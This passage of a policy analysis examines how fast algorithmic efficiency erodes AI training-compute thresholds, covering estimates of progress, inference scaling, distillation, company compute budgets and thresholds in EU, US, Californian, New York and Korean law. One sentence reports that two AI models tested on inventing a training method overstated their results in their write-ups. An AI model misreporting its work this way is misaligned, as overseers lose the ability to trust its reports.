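Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition program of 2012. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute required had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months, so g was about 1.7. They thought the true figure might be higher, because AlexNet's designers had tuned it for that level of accuracy while later designers aimed higher, and because the comparison ignores savings from less precise arithmetic.

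The result also depends on the chosen level of accuracy, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Better algorithms seem to have contributed little if the target is easy enough that early models could reach it with a little more compute. They seem to explain almost all of the progress if the target is so hard that early models might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

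For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. The formula treats progress as though each parameter became more valuable at rate p per year and each token at rate q. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so g = e^(p+q).

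In the version of the formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues prefer, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A tenfold margin would last 2.3 years at the central estimate, and between 1.2 and 4 years across the interval. The choice of formula adds uncertainty. The researchers tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten that predicted best widened the interval for the halving time to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

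Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. No comparison in the data shows a saving even half that large, because nobody trained 2014 designs with 2023 levels of compute. Algorithms also improved as budgets grew, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, progress might be up to nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper.

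### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. The tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, would have cut compute by a factor of 21.7 if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

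The missing gains turned up when the researchers varied the amount of compute. At an easy loss target, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. At a harder target it needed 29 times as much, because loss falls faster with extra compute in a Transformer than in an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

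352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first factor comes from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, and the second from a better division of compute between parameters and data. Developers following Kaplan and colleagues had made their models too large and trained them on too little text, which wasted more compute as budgets grew. All other improvements together account for only the last factor, 2.6. The total, spread over 2012 to 2023, gives a g of 2.1.

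At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips under Moore's law. So developers with large compute budgets benefited far more from the new algorithms than those with small ones.

This matters for thresholds because the measured rate depends on what researchers compare new models with. If developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts models, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they save a constant factor of two. A legislature that sets a threshold in 2026 needs to know how much less compute developers will soon need than they do now. Developers all use Transformers already, so they can't gain again from switching from LSTMs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the historical trend overstates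 how fast better pretraining algorithms will weaken a threshold set today.

However, their evidence comes from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. One objection in Epoch AI's essay is that the researchers extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the totals substantially. The researchers also ran no experiments on training data and covered no inventions after 2023. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain more recent progress because, according to the essay, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

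### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Predicting text well is only loosely related to the abilities regulators worry about, such as writing software or planning an experiment. Benchmark scores are more closely related to those abilities, but the best models soon answer nearly every question on a given benchmark, so few benchmarks remain useful long enough to show a trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that

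score = σ(s × (C − d))

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that fit all the scores best. Two models can then be compared even if nobody ever gave them the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

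To get from capability to compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a second equation:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in four sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

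g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. With k from Llama 2 alone, g is 4 and could be as low as 1, which would mean no progress. With k from Llama 3.1, g is 20 and could be as high as 50. The equation also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

In a later analysis of the capability index, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The best score also rises when developers spend more on training, so the faster growth doesn't show that g doubled.

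### Catching up with an existing model

The most direct method is to compare how much compute earlier and later developers used to reach the same score. Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement with the 10^24 cap, did this in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them.

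The slopes ranged from a twofold reduction in compute per year at one level to a 30,000-fold reduction at another. The median was 16-fold. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

The timing of two model releases inflates the 30,000-fold figure. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody had made training ten times more efficient in a week. Without Grok 3, the slope at that level is still about 3,000-fold a year. One reader suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both trained with a great deal of compute for their ability, had produced the whole result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which makes the median the better guide.

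A comparison of two models from the same company points in the same direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B about 7.5 months after the older model's release, with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months corresponds to

10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40

a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run, and some of the saving in training has simply moved to inference.

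Scher's method probably exaggerates progress in other ways. Developers increasingly train their models for the kinds of tasks in the index, and the compute figures mostly leave out post-training. Scher's own estimate of g is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's essay reviews all of this work and estimates g at 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho warns that this estimate might change from one day to the next. The essay also gives an extreme example of how Scher's kind of comparison can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, g would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

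### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What the comparison holds fixed | Period | g (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability on joined benchmarks, without distilled models | Up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) |
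| Scher, median and average | Score on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16 and 57 |
| Scher, overall judgement | Any given capability | 2025–2026 | 20 (2–200) |
| Epoch AI's essay, overall judgement | Any given capability, counting post-training compute | Early 2026 | 10 (2–50) |

*The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60, which combines several of these estimates. The 3 is the rounded central estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and the 60 is Scher's weighted average. The two ends are central results for different quantities, so the range isn't a confidence interval. The 3 describes pretraining up to 2023, and the 60 is three times what Scher actually believes.

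The biggest difference is between studies that measure loss and studies that measure benchmark scores. Better post-training can turn a model that predicts text well into one that solves mathematical problems, yet it barely changes the loss on an old collection of Wikipedia articles. The same is true of training data that developers select or write for particular tasks. Studies based on loss miss most of these gains, while studies based on benchmarks include them but also count any rise in test scores that exceeds the improvement in real ability.

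Better data may account for a large part of the efficiency gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a g of 10 implies that training became about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's essay suggests that changes in model design are unlikely to explain a gain that large, and that cleaner and more targeted data explains much of the rest. Some of that data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model, which the saving depended on.

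Distillation is also the main reason to separate catching up from progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up can learn from an existing model's outputs and already knows that the goal is achievable, while a developer at the frontier has neither advantage. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to know how compute translates into capability. Scher included them because later developers will use whatever models exist.

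Some sources appear to agree on lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that put progress at about three- to fourfold a year: the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of falling prices for using models. But the first concerns the loss after pretraining and the third the cost of running a finished model, so their similar numbers are weaker confirmation than they appear. Epoch AI's essay makes a better argument for a low rate by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, and the newer model's much higher score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, implies a g of only 2 to 5.

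For a threshold meant to cover a known, dangerous ability, the relevant rate is how fast the compute needed to match that ability falls. This rate should include gains from better data, distillation and post-training, because the reason for the fall makes no difference to the regulator. Measured this way, a threefold fall each year is probably too low an estimate for the years since 2023, and a 60-fold fall is probably too high. About tenfold a year is a reasonable guess, but the evidence can't rule out a rate several times higher or lower.

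### How soon open-weight models match closed ones

Another way to track the spread of capabilities is to measure how long it takes for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to match the best closed one. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the lag was about three months in early December 2026. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity in October.

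The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one does not measure algorithmic progress, because the later model may not have needed less compute. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that matches a closed one after three months. If both took the same compute to train, there was no gain in efficiency, and the second company merely started later or worked more slowly. If the second model took half as much compute, there was a saving, but it might reflect waste by the first company rather than three months of progress.

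Turning a short lag into a yearly rate also magnifies errors. If F₁ is the compute for the first model, F₂ the compute for the second and T the lag in years, the implied rate is

g = (F₁/F₂)^(1/T)

Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With a lag of three months, 1/T is 4, so if the ratio is off by that much, g is off by a factor of 2.2^4, or about 23.

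The lag does show how long a restriction on the leading closed models can keep an ability from becoming widely available. If a regulator discovers a dangerous ability when a company releases a closed model, it may have only a few months before an open-weight model has the same ability, whether or not that model used less compute. The longer lag in cybersecurity leaves a little more time to fix vulnerabilities. It may also mean that general benchmarks overstate how close open-weight models are to the frontier in demanding practical work.

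### Whether AI will speed up the research

All these estimates describe progress made mainly by human researchers. If AI doubled the pace, developers would make two years' worth of efficiency gains in one year, so g would become g². A g of 3 would rise to 9 and a g of 10 to 100, and every margin would last half as long.

AI is already doing a growing share of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would take. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a similar trend in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working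 days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

Faster work on individual tasks need not mean equally fast progress in algorithms. A researcher who writes code twice as quickly may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. The effect is also hard to measure from inside a company. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown people answer such questions unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR argues in a note that the uplift to Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold, and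 it published an independent assessment of the acceleration at the company in October 2026.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested the step that matters most for g, inventing a better way to train models. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. This is one task, and models have been improving quickly, but the results suggest that in autumn 2026 AI was much better at carrying out research than at finding the ideas that lower the compute needed for a given ability.

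Better models might change that, and much would then depend on how much extra research effort raises efficiency. Economists describe this with a number r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers brings the next one sooner, and progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips. Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's essay points out that these estimates are based on a g of 3, so a g of 10 would raise them.

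The essay adds that these estimates ignore scale dependence, which works in the other direction. If most savings come from a few inventions that help only in large training runs, thousands of AI researchers can't produce them by thinking harder. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. Ho expects such bottlenecks to be strong, but still puts the chance of efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a single year at about 15%. Better data could be a way around these bottlenecks, since AI researchers might improve training tasks and examples without much larger runs.

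If the bottleneck is real, a cap on training compute would slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap, because developers could no longer test new methods in the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention regulatory limits on compute among the things that could slow algorithmic progress. Nobody knows how much a cap would slow it, and developers could still improve their data. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would also need to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, but that would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

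## Capability gains that training compute does not count

A legislature could keep up with more efficient training by amending its threshold every year, but only as long as the operations it counts are the ones that make models capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), a joint article with writers from a Google DeepMind newsletter, argues that this is less and less true, for three reasons. Some stages of training add far more capability per operation than others. Developers also spend compute on methods that the usual count leaves out. And what a model can do in practice depends on more than its training, particularly its tools and how much compute it uses for each answer.

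### Operations of unequal value

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, so it made little difference how regulators treated the rest. Developers have since added *reasoning training*, in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that led to correct answers. The standard method of measuring training compute adds the operations used in reasoning training to those used in pretraining, as if they were interchangeable.

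Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, which is within the margin of error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pretraining.

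Some of o1's advantage comes from spending longer on each answer, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning training. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero also improved substantially, with its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rising from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

A regulator might try to correct the total by giving post-training operations a higher weight:

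C = P + w × Q

where P is pretraining compute, Q is post-training compute and w is the weight. But no single value of w seems to fit. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points to reports that xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, apparently without much improvement to show for it. If so, w is well above 1 for the first few percent of extra compute and much lower later on. It probably also depends on how good the pretrained model was.

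Leaving out post-training is no longer a solution either. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining would omit about half of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 10% of pretraining compute would match it within five months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. But most of the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pretraining, which by then would make up no more than half of the compute regulators were counting.

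### Compute that went into other models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student can learn from text the teacher wrote. A developer with full access to the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Both methods use compute to train the teacher, run it and train the student. Regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student, although the EU also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data.

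Suppose training the teacher takes 100 units of compute, generating its answers takes 1, and training the student on them takes 5. The student's official total is then 5 or 6 units, depending on whether the rule counts generating the answers, but producing its abilities took 106 units in all.

Developers now routinely use one model to help train another. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, an unusually large share. According to Epoch AI, developers also use models to filter and improve training data, and the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used them to create practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes.

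Reinforcement learning often also needs a *reward model*, a separate model that grades the answers. Building one can involve generating millions of responses. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward model for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Epoch AI, existing rules do not count the compute that goes into reward models.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would give absurd results in many cases. A university group that fine-tuned a tiny model on a few thousand chatbot answers would have to count the chatbot's entire training run. It is also hard to establish where a model's training text came from. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, which might mean that Z.ai distilled Claude or only that the web contains a lot of text by Claude. Denain and Wu (2026) give the observation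 little weight for that reason in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

The missing compute matters less if a threshold is meant to detect new dangers, because someone must train the teacher before anyone can distil it, and the teacher's own total will be high. This assumes that regulators learn about the teacher. Ord thinks that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a company places a model on the European market, so a company could use a powerful teacher internally without oversight. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal work that reads the Act more broadly and finds only narrow exceptions for AI used internally. If the threshold is a cap, the missing compute is a serious problem whether or not regulators learn about the teacher, because the cap is supposed to stop the student as well.

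### More computing for each answer

A trained model can also perform better if it gets more computing when it answers, which is known as *inference scaling*. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a clean example because its final network has a rating with the extra computing and a rating without it. By itself, the network looks at the board and picks a move. With search, the program consults the network thousands of times per move to examine how the game might continue. Ord gives the ratings as 3,055 without search, about the level of the best human players, and 5,185 with it. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points weaker has an expected score of

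1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The two versions have the same training compute, but with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

Language models can use extra compute during inference by writing out longer chains of reasoning or making many attempts at a problem. Ord cites research by Epoch AI which suggests that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. The gains often level off after a few factors of ten. If they didn't, 10,000 times as much inference compute would match between 81 (3^4) and 10,000 (10^4) times as much pretraining compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27, a thousandfold difference that is near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. The example optimistically assumes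 that the gains continue that far, but companies are working to extend them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

The cost depends on how many answers someone needs. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, at 2 operations per parameter per token. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute needs 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour and a half on a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs less than $3. A billion such answers would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, and cost almost $3 billion. Real costs would be higher, since chips usually run less efficiently when they generate answers.

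Ord's conclusions for governance follow from this difference. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference compute, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so its initial economic effects will be smaller. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers do, which would give policymakers some time to study them. Thieves would gain less from stealing a model that is expensive to run at scale. However, someone who wants a few answers about biological weapons doesn't need scale, and inference scaling increases the number of models that can provide those answers. Developers can also spread inference over many data centres more easily than pretraining. Ord therefore expects export controls, checks on cloud customers and monitoring of the largest data centres to become less effective.

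*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), an earlier version of the argument, was more pessimistic about training thresholds. By October, Ord argued that inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and dangerous abilities but is not a sufficient reason to abandon thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be the ones that took the most compute to train. This is a good defence of a threshold near the frontier, but not of one meant to mark a fixed level of danger, because smaller models can reach that level if someone pays for longer answers.

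Existing rules mostly ignore the problem. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI, and found that all three apply based on training compute and none attaches obligations to inference. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the duties of developers above the threshold, does require them to account for inference compute. The two findings are compatible because a developer in the EU has to consider long reasoning when it assesses a model above the threshold, but long reasoning can't push a model over the threshold.

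Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference directly. Fifteen of them rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none would be adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Ansari assumed that people use a model through a major commercial provider, and these controls are much less effective when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

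Tools make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI's examples are Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models work with a programmer's files and other software, and o3, which performed significantly better with tools than without. Adding inference compute to the official total would not capture this improvement, because most of it comes from the design of the software around the model.

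### Counting a company's compute

Reinforcement learning, synthetic data, experiments and long answers all need chips, so a company that does more of them has to own or rent more computing power, even if its final training runs stay the same size. A company's total compute might therefore still indicate whether it is at the frontier after the compute for any single model no longer does.

Figures on how companies divide their compute give this reply some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, of which $1.8 billion went on running models for users and $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. The estimate relies on documents for investors that included projections for the last quarter, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. Denain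 and Wu later found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, using documents from their stock market listings:

| Company and period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

In these figures, a final run includes pretraining and post-training. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. The gap in spending overstates the gap in operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. MiniMax's share is uncertain, since its video models account for a large part of it and their training compute is hard to estimate. But at all three companies, a count based on final runs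 would leave out most of the spending.

GPT-5 is the clearest case in which a company's total compute is more informative than the training compute of its newest model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator who looked only at the newest model's training compute would have wrongly concluded that the company was slowing down. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training.

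Total research and development spending on computing also separates large developers from small ones. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's entire budget for this would have paid for roughly one run of 10^26 FLOP, while OpenAI's was 35 times as large. Companies behind the frontier can copy ideas that others have tested, but Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

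Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's total compute fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's electricity capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. A regulator with the power to demand invoices could presumably make more accurate estimates.

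Deciding which compute belongs in the total would be harder. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, about 60% of its reported cloud bill. Training's share has probably fallen since then, because the company has many more customers to serve. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but such a total increasingly reflects how popular a company's products are.

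A threshold based on total compute would also apply to companies that aren't developing frontier models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies or is used to select posts and advertisements for social networks. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the compute, since SpaceX rents a whole data centre to Anthropic.

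Research and development compute would be a better measure than total compute, but companies would have to separate it from the compute they use to serve customers. The same chips can do both, and reinforcement learning, like serving, consists largely of generating answers. Epoch AI already faced a similar ambiguity in existing figures, and had to combine OpenAI's "training" and "research" expenses because it didn't know how the company distinguished them.

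Counting compute by company instead of by model still misses capability gained by distilling another company's model. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax ran a large distillation campaign against Claude and extracted more than 13 million exchanges. A regulator who added up all of MiniMax's compute would include the compute used to train on those exchanges, but not the much larger amount Anthropic used to develop Claude.

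## How the thresholds in AI laws have fared since 2023

Governments have used training compute thresholds in AI rules since October 2023, and none appears to have changed a threshold after it took effect. A president revoked the first threshold before it could become outdated, and a governor vetoed another. Most of the later laws reused the first threshold, 10^26.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires or triggers | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
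|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report training plans, security measures and test results | Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission presumes systemic risk, and the developer must test the model and reduce its risks | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
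| California SB 1047, August 2024 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plans, yearly outside audits, a way to shut the model down | A state agency, from 2027 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23 | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose if it produces language, or makes images or video from text | European Commission | In use |
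| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety information, reports of serious incidents | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree, January 2026 | 10^26 | Developers assess and manage risks throughout the model's life | The government, by decree | In force |

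Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) counts the New York and Illinois laws among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

Using the same threshold everywhere makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several places, but models trained with that much compute become more capable over time. California adopted the 10^26 threshold almost two years after President Biden did. If the compute needed for a given capability fell between threefold and tenfold a year over that period, a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025 could do what would have taken about 8 to 80 times as much compute in October 2023.

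### Revoked, vetoed and redrafted

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. It covered training runs above 10^26 operations that companies were planning or had already started. It also had a limit on speed, which required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of that speed needs about 100,000 chips like the Nvidia H100. At 40% of its peak, it would finish a 10^26 run in 29 days:

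10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to keep these limits up to date. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, probably the first released model above 10^26 operations, came out the following month. The order therefore provides little evidence of how long a threshold stays useful, although its cluster limit would have become outdated quickly. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, is about fifteen times as large as a cluster at that limit.

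The European Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold, but it raised a lower one while preparing its guidelines. In its April 2025 consultation, it suggested treating models above 10^22 operations as general-purpose, then raised the number to 10^23 in the final version three months later. Because these guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law, it can revise them without the procedure for amending Article 51.

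The guidelines also contain a relative threshold, under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25. Few modifications use that much. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, improved substantially at mathematics with about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Another company that achieved the same gain on an open-weight model with that share of compute would stay below the threshold.

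California's SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to revise the definition of a covered model, including its threshold, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to a board's approval. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in effect until it acted, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

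The agency's power had a limit, however. A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that amount, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. At the December 2026 rent of $6.62 an hour for an Nvidia B200, $100 million pays for about

100/204 × 10^26 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations

because a full 10^26 run costs about $204 million. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, but the cost test would still have excluded runs below 4.9 × 10^25. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have excluded larger and larger runs.

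The bill was also more demanding than its successor. Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire auditors every year and maintain a "kill switch", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill would also have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers the bill was meant to address were hypothetical.

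Newsom made a different argument in his veto message. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This problem, known as under-inclusion, is a serious objection to any rule that relies on training compute alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts whom Newsom then convened, still called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised policymakers to set up ways of changing both the numbers and the measures behind them.

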